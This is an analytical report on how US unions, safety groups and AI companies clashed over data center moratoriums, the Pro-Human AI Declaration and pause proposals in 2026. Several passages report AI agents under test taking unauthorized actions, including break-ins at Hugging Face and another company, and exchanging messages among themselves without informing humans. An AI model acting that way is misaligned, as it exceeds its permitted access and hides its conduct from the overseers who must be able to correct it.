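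Data center construction work is very unevenly spread. In June the Census Bureau put data centers at only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). But union officials told Levy (2026), for *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, that data centers provide at least 40 percent of the hours that building trades members work in central Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local around Washington, D.C. The power plants that data centers need have also revived a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania, which had recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200.

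Construction unions also have formal ties to the companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions with more than three million members, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement for the Michigan campus in April. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program that trains electricians. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by October, the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums.

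In return, the companies get political help. Union members fill town meetings where hardly anybody else speaks for a project. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban. Unions also fought a statewide moratorium in Maine, which failed after a veto. Levy reports that they opposed two measures short of a ban as well, a proposal in Illinois to make data centers supply their own energy and an attempt to end Virginia's tax exemption. These two positions are hard to reconcile with the AFL-CIO's demand that technology companies pay their share of energy costs.

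Mark McManus, the plumbers' president, says that if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". This is a good argument against a boycott, because only about a third of commercial construction is union work and nonunion contractors could take over. But it's a poor argument against the Sanders bill, which would stop union and nonunion builders alike.

Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has a different objection, that a burst of good construction jobs isn't worth the loss of "many, many long-term jobs" (Truthout, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*). Don Slaiman of the IBEW's Washington-area local disputes that the work is temporary. He told NPR that his union has contracts extending years ahead and that members will keep upgrading the equipment inside data centers (Hsu, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth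 of AI*). He may be right about his own members, but longer contracts for electricians don't answer Shakir's point, which is mainly about everyone else's jobs.

### The unions on the other side

Slaiman argued in the New York Times in August that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian in September that labor must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible, as Mills Rodrigo recounts. Slaiman's list mixes older services with chatbots, the new service driving the data center boom, and an office worker could reasonably want to keep online banking without wanting more machines that can do her job.

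National Nurses United formally backs the Sanders bill. Its co-president, Jamie Brown, says hospitals are using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and override nurses' judgment, and she calls the spread of data centers a crisis of public health, the environment and workers' rights. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union also wants to slow down. Truthout lists her union among the bill's backers, but Bloomberg Law reports it hasn't formally endorsed the bill.

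In August, delegates of the public employees' union AFSCME passed the resolution *Data Centers* (2026), which objects to higher power costs, pressure on water systems, noise, and subsidies that cost governments more than they bring in. The delegates also fear that towns will privatize their water systems to meet the demand. They resolved that AFSCME "should consider supporting" state and local moratoriums "as appropriate", to give officials time to assess the impact. They did not endorse a national ban, and they asked for prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships on any data centers that are built, as the building trades do.

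Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium, but her union doesn't support it. She told reporters, "we are deferring to the AFL-CIO". The AFT runs a training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics inside the union think the partnership has made its leaders too accommodating, but nothing public shows that the money decided her position on data centers.

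The AFL-CIO has refused to back a moratorium. Its president, Liz Shuler, said in June that the country needs guardrails on AI but "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there". Its convention that month asked instead that union members build the data centers and that technology companies pay for their energy and water. Nelson said this fell short. The Washington State Labor Council took a similar position to the AFL-CIO in its *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026), which welcomes the jobs and acknowledges the strain on power and water.

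| Union | Main concern for its members | Position on a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades, including the IBEW | Construction work | Against |
| National Nurses United | Staffing software, surveillance, replaced judgment | For the Sanders bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Monitoring and displacement | For slowing down, without a formal endorsement |
| Office and Professional Employees | The technology that data centers make possible | Against building data centers |
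| AFSCME (public employees) | Budgets, water, utility costs | Open to state and local bans |
| AFT (teachers) | Safeguards on AI | Defers to the AFL-CIO |

A union's position depends mostly on whether its members build the machines, work alongside them or pay for them. An electrician's most urgent danger is running out of work, while a nurse's is software that overrules her. Labor therefore has no single ranking of AI threats, and the apparent one partly reflects the federation's need to keep very different unions together. The federation can safely put surveillance, consent and bargaining first because no large member union objects to them, but it can't easily adopt a demand that would put hundreds of thousands of its own members out of work.

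Members' jobs don't fully explain the unions' positions on the moratorium. The American Association of University Professors, which is affiliated with the AFT and whose members do similar work, endorsed the moratorium that the AFT declined to support. The concern about losing control of AI came from Sanders in this dispute, and it wasn't among the unions' main arguments on either side.

Some writers on the left think the two camps could still work together. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility gives construction unions a chance to demand safety rules, job protection and a share of profits from the AI companies. The idea is plausible because the companies need the unions' political support. But the unions would have to be willing to withhold it, and so far they have mostly offered it in exchange for work.

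### The November votes and the December law

On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine, and rejected 13 measures in favor of data centers. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

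According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), voters' main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control. Catastrophic AI was not among them. The measures aren't a fair sample of the country, since towns tend to hold such votes where opponents have already organized, and nine of the 40 results had no legal force. Still, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where the building trades depend heavily on data center construction. The unions' presence at town meetings had not persuaded the voters.

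Congress moved the other way within weeks. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced in September, passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3. The Act limits the scope and length of environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits over permits and makes it harder for a president to revoke them. It also gives federal officials more authority to approve large transmission lines (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

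The bill is not mainly about data centers, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them. Business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported it, while most environmental groups and most House Democrats opposed it. The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), from a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of AI and objects that it overrides local, state and Tribal powers. The provisions that Geman and Blum describe concern power lines, reviews and lawsuits rather than town zoning, so the November bans on data centers themselves will probably survive.

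The Act does answer one of the residents' complaints by requiring federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $3.5 billion a year equals a little over two weeks of spending on data center construction at July's pace, so it's unlikely to slow the companies down.

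Electricians gain work from the Act, and residents may get lower bills. The Act does nothing for office workers who fear replacement or researchers who fear the next model, and it may make computing power grow faster. Federal agencies now have to write the rules, and Geman expects new lobbying over what data centers pay.

### Why safety groups mostly stayed away

Sanders took much of his case from the safety community, but no major safety organization seems to have campaigned for or against the moratorium. Even people who want the option of a pause don't necessarily want one now. In July, employees of AI companies asked Washington to support international tools for pacing AI development, which Sanders described to the executives as a "pause button". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI risk, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a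 pause", according to Fortune (2026).

The safety case for a moratorium is stronger than this silence suggests. Computing power is one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can measure, which is why California's safety bills used it as their threshold. Data center construction is hard to hide, and a ban on upgrades would keep companies from filling old buildings with newer chips. Over several years, a moratorium that included such a ban would slow frontier AI considerably.

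The moratorium would do much less about models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on existing computers. A company could also train a stronger model without building a new data center. If it ran the chips from a typical three-month training run for a year instead, it would have four times as much computing. Better training methods would add to that. The moratorium has no rules on testing, monitoring or shutting down models in the meantime, because federal review comes only with the laws that would end it.

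Data center construction might also move abroad. The sponsors anticipated this and included a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Almost no country has laws that would meet all the bill's conditions, so the United States would have to cut off nearly every country, including its allies. That would hold back AI projects that depend on American hardware, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to make their own. A safety campaigner who wants an international agreement might see the ban as a useful threat or as likely to ruin the negotiations.

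Safety groups may also have had a more practical reason to stay out of the moratorium campaign. They had just worked with the AFL-CIO against pre-emption, and joining would have put them in conflict with the federation's construction unions. Sanders's ban on superintelligence avoids some of this conflict because it applies to AI development rather than data center construction. But companies are spending so much on data centers partly because they expect much more powerful models, so the building trades could lose work under that ban too.

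## The Pro-Human AI Declaration: a coalition written down

Safety groups stayed out of the fight over data centers, but by then one of them, the Future of Life Institute, had already allied with several labor organizations. The institute, which had called for a pause on frontier models in 2023, gathered about 90 people in New Orleans in January 2026 to agree on principles for AI, and published them on March 4 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), evangelical leaders, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former chief strategist to Donald Trump.

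### Ninety guests and no companies

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, sent the invitations. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. The guest list is still private, so it's unclear which unions sent representatives. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, couldn't attend but helped draft the declaration.

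The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had endorsed the 23 principles it produced at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that it deliberately left the companies out this time because corporate views eventually dominate any discussion that includes them. The companies' absence also made agreement easier, since few of the guests would have had to change their conduct to follow the declaration's principles.

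The least popular position won approval from 94 percent of those present, or about five objections if all 90 voted. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies shouldn't profit from children's attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not become a legal person. The published principles include the last two but cover the first only in part, with a rule against AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction.

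### What the principles cover

The declaration has 33 principles, the number also given in the organizers' announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), though AFP counted 34 in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They fall under five themes: human control, concentrated power, family and personal life, individual liberty, and accountability for AI companies. Sorting them by where the concern comes from groups them differently, though a few could fit in more than one row.

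| Closest to | Principles |
|---|---|
| Safety community (9) | Human control (two principles); no race to superintelligence; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight; no lock-in of humanity's future; no enfeeblement of users; independent safety standards |
| Labor and the left (8) | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no corporate welfare; democratic authority over major transitions; data rights; psychological privacy; no liability shield; no regulatory capture |
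| Both (3) | Developer liability; explanations of failures; honesty about capabilities |
| Neither (13) | Family and community; child protection; children's "right to grow"; chatbot testing; labels on AI content; no deceptive identity; no addiction; no AI personhood; liberty; trustworthiness; genuine value; criminal penalties for executives; loyalty in professions such as medicine |

Most of the provisions in the declaration's largest group are about children, families and relationships with chatbots. Parents' groups and churches put these issues first, and safety researchers and shop stewards have little reason to object.

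The declaration's safety principles are fairly precise. They prohibit designing AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These abilities make up much of Bengio and colleagues' list of those needed for a loss of control. The principles also require outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems. Malicious use, the other half of the AI safety community's concerns, is nearly absent. No principle deals directly with AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

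The labor principles are much vaguer. The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes monopolies because they "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", a reason that any conservative can accept and that has nothing to do with wages. It says prosperity "should be shared broadly", but includes no tax, dividend or public ownership to achieve this. A socialist who wants to nationalize the laboratories and someone who expects economic growth to spread the wealth could both sign that sentence.

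None of the 33 principles contains the words "worker", "union" or "wage". The word "jobs" occurs only in the preamble, and in the PDF edition the Future of Life Institute (2026) signed the preamble itself, while the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles that follow. The declaration doesn't address collective bargaining, the right to strike, surveillance at work or dismissal by software. It also doesn't address consent or payment for authors and artists whose work is used in training, because the principle on data rights covers only personal data, which doesn't include novels. Including these demands might have driven away some of the coalition's conservative members. Since the discussions were private, it's impossible to tell whether anyone proposed them.

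A few principles would help workers without naming them. If AI can't act as a liability shield, a hospital can't blame its software for a wrong diagnosis. The principle on psychological privacy resembles the law California passed in September against employers using AI to infer workers' emotions. But "meaningful human control" requires only that humans can understand and override the system, and those humans can be warehouse managers rather than workers.

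The campaign group Ekō's petition for the declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is closer to the left than the declaration itself. Ekō argues that AI "was built on our collective human knowledge and creativity" and should therefore enrich everyone. This is the enclosure argument, which the declaration leaves out.

The organizers connect the two lists through the phrase "race to replace". Tegmark told AFP that companies want to build superintelligence, which by definition could replace every human job. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would also protect more jobs than any other measure yet proposed. It would do little for a driver whose employer already films his eyes, because that kind of monitoring needs only ordinary software.

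### Who signed, and who didn't

Three well-known labor organizations signed: the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. A professional association of audiobook narrators also signed, as did Weingarten and several SAG-AFTRA officials as individuals. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. Nguyen's article at first listed the federation as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later carried a correction that the Tech Institute is a separate entity.

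The Writers Guild, the Teamsters, AFSCME, the Service Employees, National Nurses United and the construction unions are absent from the list. None seems to have publicly explained why. The construction unions could lose work under a ban on superintelligence, so the AFL-CIO may have preferred to let its Tech Institute sign alone. The unions that did sign had more to gain. Teachers work with the children whom many of the principles protect, and SAG-AFTRA had already supported a frontier-safety bill in 2024.

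The anti-capitalist left is barely represented among the signatories. Progressive Democrats of America, the Arizona Green Party and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed, but no well-known socialist organization did. The safety campaigners that signed include Pause AI, ControlAI and Encode.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute published in October 2025, called only for a prohibition. The institute's summary of its first signatories, reproduced on Hardin's page, lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, five Nobel laureates, a former president of Ireland and the actor Stephen Fry. It mentions hundreds of others but no union or union leader. The declaration repeats the demand in almost the same terms as one of 33 principles, and this time three labor organizations signed. Combining the demand with principles on liability, monopolies and child safety probably won support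 that it couldn't have won alone.

### The trouble with Bannon, and with billionaires

Critics of the declaration soon appeared on both the left and the right, though Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats had told Nguyen in March that he could not foresee opposition from either side.

The harshest criticism came from the far left. In September, the World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimizing fascists by sharing a platform with Bannon and Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The website, which is Trotskyist and generally hostile to union leaders, also pointed out that Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021.

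The donations aren't evidence that AI companies run the institute. Musk's gift is more than ten years old, the institute kept his industry out of the New Orleans meeting, and Buterin doesn't own one of the leading laboratories. But unions are funded by dues, and their members can vote the leaders out. An organization with a single gift of that size can spend for years without asking anybody, and its allies have no vote on how it spends the money.

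Spitfire News, whose reporter attended a town hall of the campaign group Humans First in New York, made the more practical objection that a left-right alliance may pass a law, but Republicans will often enforce it. The organizers supported a Florida bill requiring a parent's permission before a child could use a chatbot companion. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's identity, and nearly everyone at the meeting had just raised a hand to say they feared mass surveillance. The declaration is vulnerable to the same problem, because it calls for both child protection and privacy but doesn't specify what happens when they conflict.

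Humans First, which signed the declaration, is the best available test of whether the two sides can run an organization together. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and began with organizers from the left and the right. A month after the New York meeting, it relaunched under Kremer as a group of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She told the paper that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". Some of Trump's allies suspected that the group was a front for effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers that has funded much AI safety work. Kremer denied taking money from the movement.

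Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, emphasizes the coalition's breadth. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck are "fighting for the same thing". Weingarten's reason is tactical. She told Nguyen that the AFT alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that unions, churches and a few opponents together would make them nervous. Catherine Bracy of Tech Equity, a signatory on the left, writes in *The Critics are Right* that progressive work on AI "lacks soul" because it concentrates on economic structures, and that the most compelling argument for regulation she has heard came from Bannon.

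Javorsky said she kept hearing in New Orleans that nobody will have the luxury of debating other issues unless this one goes right. This makes sense to anyone who already accepts the safety community's ranking, since a catastrophe would make every other dispute pointless. But it is a poor answer for a union organizer whose members face deportation now and who doubts that superintelligence is near, because it asks her to put her most urgent danger second.

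### Will the safety demands survive the coalition?

Some people in the safety community worry instead that a popular movement will drop existential risk. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that this will happen as the movement tries to address everyone's complaints. He would rather rely on experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation. Alex McCoy, who ran the left-wing side of Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whoever is organized. He sees the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of a deeper one, a few unaccountable billionaires.

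Opinion research gives Leicht some reason to worry. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February poll that gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. Some 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety and who also signed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Both results can be true, because people can support a ban without caring about it most. Similarly, signatories to the declaration didn't have to rank its principles, so each could keep its own priorities and fight hardest for those.

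The declaration's vagueness also leaves much to be worked out. When Project Liberty Institute signed, it noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

### What the signatories have done since

The coalition's members have done fairly little together, at least in public. The institute announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, but that was its own project. It later signed the workers' letter to Congress that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped write. The coalition as a whole does not seem to have produced a bill.

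The largest joint event was the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held in Washington on September 15. Liz Shuler, Weingarten and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA spoke there, although Shuler's AFL-CIO hadn't signed the declaration. Sanders said he would introduce his bill to ban superintelligence the following week. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, though that doesn't show the assembly persuaded her.

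The speakers agreed about the companies but not about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. This is a serious disagreement for the safety community, because an American ban on superintelligence without an agreement with China might only change which country builds it. It's also hard to negotiate a treaty with a government while cutting off its industry.

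The assembly also launched a campaign to "freeze AI" and called a national walkout for October 20. Most American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so the union leaders on the platform could not simply have called their members out on strike. Kremer's group planned a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour, a cause that puts it against the construction unions in Shuler's federation.

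The Pro-Human AI Coalition may be a more durable result. It is a separate body of more than 50 organizations that the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre helped start. It says its members work in technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research, and doesn't mention labor. Its plans include coordinating policy work across states, and the World Socialist Web Site reports that the coalition's first target is the legislative sessions that open in January.

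The institute could do only limited election work because it is a charity and can't endorse or campaign for candidates. Two days after the November midterms, Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, nonetheless titled his statement on the Senate results *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026). Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but at least as much because of electricity bills, lost jobs and the summer's security breaches as because of the declaration's principles.

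## Unions that took up the safety warnings in 2026

In 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) came closer to the AI safety community's view of the dangers than any other large American union. Most of its 1.8 million members work in schools, but it also represents nurses, college staff and government employees. In July 2025 the union accepted money from three AI companies to train teachers. On December 1, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an immediate pause on the most dangerous AI systems. Until then, that demand had come mostly from safety campaigners and Bernie Sanders.

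### An academy with three sponsors

The AFT launched the National Academy for AI Instruction on July 8, 2025, to train 400,000 educators. Microsoft is paying $12.5 million of the academy's five-year, $23 million budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). That is $57.50 per educator, which won't pay for much more than a short course.

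Weingarten defended the partnership as the way to influence the companies. "If we want it to be better, we have to engage," she told members, as Education Week (2025) reported. Unions often deal with employers they distrust, but the AI companies don't employ teachers, and a teachers' strike would have done them little harm. The union could offer its endorsement, but it gave much of that away at the start by launching the academy.

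Two leaders of the AFT's New York City local wrote to Weingarten that September, complaining that rank-and-file members had had little say. *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025) called for the academy to teach about racial bias, the badly paid people who label training data, and the water and electricity that data centers use. It did not call for closing the academy. Other critics were harsher. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local, told Truthout that the national union had spent too much effort helping teachers adapt to AI and too little organizing them to resist its misuse. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy, helped the critics' case by writing that if it worked for teachers, it might show how to train people in other occupations.

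None of these critics named loss of control. Their complaints were about members' power inside the union and about harms already on labor's list.

### Limits on classroom AI

By the spring of 2026, Weingarten's tone had hardened. At an event with Sanders on Capitol Hill, she called AI the most fundamental change of her lifetime and perhaps of all history. According to the AFT's account, she warned that technology companies would make the decisions alone while working people and children suffered the consequences.

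In a speech in Washington on May 27, she demanded no screens before third grade, no AI tools for elementary school pupils to use themselves, and no companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, for anyone under 16. She also called for research that the industry doesn't fund and a "tech tax" on the big companies, as the union announced in *'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On'*. She said she did not want a total ban on AI.

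By then, the union controlled the academy's course but had not yet changed what the companies sold to schools. Weingarten said the sponsors had kept their promise not to interfere with the curriculum, but had been slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have had to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*).

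On July 18 the AFT adopted a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, under five headings: threats to democracy, the environment, jobs and workers' rights, children, and inequality. Its boldest demand is that workers have the right to refuse unsafe or untested AI systems that an employer brings in without consulting them, and be protected from retaliation. The union also resolved to support research without industry funding and to promote the academy that Microsoft and OpenAI fund.

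The AFT's own list of demands has no heading on loss of control. The union did oppose the unrestricted use of AI in war, but mainly because it could leave decisions about war to a powerful few and distance people from the consequences. Its leaders knew the argument about loss of control, since the AFT had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, which includes a ban on a race to superintelligence. They left that ban out of the union's list four months later, which suggests that signing had not yet changed their priorities.

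### What happened between July and December

That summer it became public that AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action in the outside world, including a break-in at another company. The political effect was large because campaigners for a pause could now point to something that had already happened. Sanders (2026) opened *Pause AI Development NOW* with messages that agents had sent one another about sacrifice and obeying the collective. These messages are dramatic but weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of heroic sacrifices. His stronger point was that no agent had told a human what was going on.

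On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways to slow that process. The statement lists 1,171 signatories, and by September more than 1,300 people had signed. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the statement as a response to the OpenAI incident, though the signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

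The workers' letter was unusual because management signed it alongside staff. Signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They appealed to governments because, they said, competition makes companies unwilling to slow down alone. Unions face a similar problem, since winning higher pay at one firm puts that firm at a disadvantage. That is why they try to bargain with a whole industry at once. The AI employees wanted governments to address safety across the whole industry in a similar way.

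In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

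Such estimates are rough. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI, although a narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one that includes it. Still, Hubinger's estimate was not far from his field's usual answers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described years-old warnings as breaking into the mainstream.

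Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed within days with an essay arguing that AI development was moving too fast to be safe (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). He wanted companies and countries to cooperate on pacing it and to let in more outside observers. According to the VentureBeat journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Amodei also thought AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Franzen was unpersuaded and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is closer to what most unions fear.

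Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A weak draft bill from his company, Anthropic, had leaked the month before, which was a reason to watch its lobbying as well as his writing.

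Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, but on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### From school privacy to extinction in two weeks

Meanwhile, Weingarten was finishing a deal with Microsoft. On September 8 she and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, which the AFT (2026) called legally enforceable. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to Weingarten, read the agreement closely and found gaps. The agreement bars Microsoft from training models on student and teacher data, but its definitions exclude general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. School districts get the protections only if they ask, and the agreement expires in two years. If that reading is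 right, the standard is a modest gain.

The AFT president spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15 and published a column titled *AI safety must be the priority* on September 20. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes her as writing that "apocalyptic warnings" about rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were no longer science fiction. In under two weeks, she had used "AI safety" to refer to both the handling of pupils' data and the prevention of human extinction.

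Weingarten's December statement, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), demands an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that "pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until there are enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement. That goes further than anything the executives or the July signatories had proposed.

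| Proposal | What would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; governments would develop ways to slow automated AI research | Not specified |
| Sanders, September | Superintelligence; other advanced research | Permanently for superintelligence; until strict US safety rules for the rest |
| Amodei, November | Using a much stronger model to build the next one; training the government blocks as too risky | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the stronger model |
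| Weingarten, December | Frontier systems with potentially catastrophic risks; recursive self-improvement | Until verified safeguards exist; no end date for self-improvement |

Her wording leaves open who decides which systems are potentially catastrophic, so a company could say that its own models are not, though that would be awkward for Anthropic after Hubinger's public estimate.

Weingarten twice cites warnings from inside the companies, so the employees who spoke up probably did a lot to persuade her. Left-wing writers had long dismissed executives' warnings as a sales pitch, but that explanation fits poorly when the person giving the warning has quit. Union leaders are also used to believing staff over management about what happens in a workplace.

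### What she kept from the old list

Much of the December statement resembles the July resolution. Weingarten blames commercial competition, objects that the race continues without the public's consent, and says that companies show too little regard for workers' economic security. She says that no company should decide alone how much risk humanity must accept, and that people must not surrender important decisions to machines or to "the handful of corporations that own them". This combines unions' usual concern about corporate control of AI with safety researchers' usual concern about humans losing control to machines.

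Her remedy also comes from union practice. She doesn't trust voluntary promises and, as in a union contract, wants binding, independently checked commitments, "as we already require" of AI companies in schools. The school standard is a weak precedent, though, if its definitions exclude the most widely used products. She also kept the academy and said her call was no reason to walk away from companies that accept real safeguards.

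The unions' concern about pensions is the hardest to reconcile with a pause on frontier AI. On September 15, the day of the assembly, the AFT (2026) wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanding an investigation of the AI industry's debts, which it called an existential threat to members' retirement security. Weingarten repeated the warning in December, but a pause could itself bring down the share prices she fears will collapse. Mills Rodrigo argues that union members' financial futures depend on AI's success whatever position they take on it.

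Suppose a pension fund holds half its money in shares, a third of those shares are in companies that depend on AI, and a pause cuts the price of those AI shares by 30 percent. The fund would lose 5 percent of its value. Teachers' funds lost far more in the crash of 2008, so a loss this size wouldn't be existential. Weingarten could also reply that if there is a bubble, it will burst anyway and do more damage later. But she doesn't seem to have told members that the two demands are in tension.

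She issued the call as her own, writing "I am calling" and mentioning no vote by members, delegates or the union's executive council. The July resolution does not mention a pause. The AFT holds its conventions every two years, so delegates may not vote on one until 2028, though the council could act sooner. For now, the December statement is good evidence that the union's president has changed how she ranks the dangers, but only weak evidence that its members have.

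### AI company staff as workers

Some people who build AI have tried to organize. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union. They were motivated less by pay than by Google's decision to drop a promise not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, and by its business with the Israeli military. They worried mainly about what people would do with a working system, which is closer to labor's idea of the danger than to loss of control, although the victims they had in mind were not workers. When British law forces a company to recognize a union, the company has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the staff could get a say over military contracts only with Google's consent or by refusing work.

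OpenAI's safety researchers had no union when the company dismissed three of them, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, even though talking to METR was his job. The three researchers warned in an open letter that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

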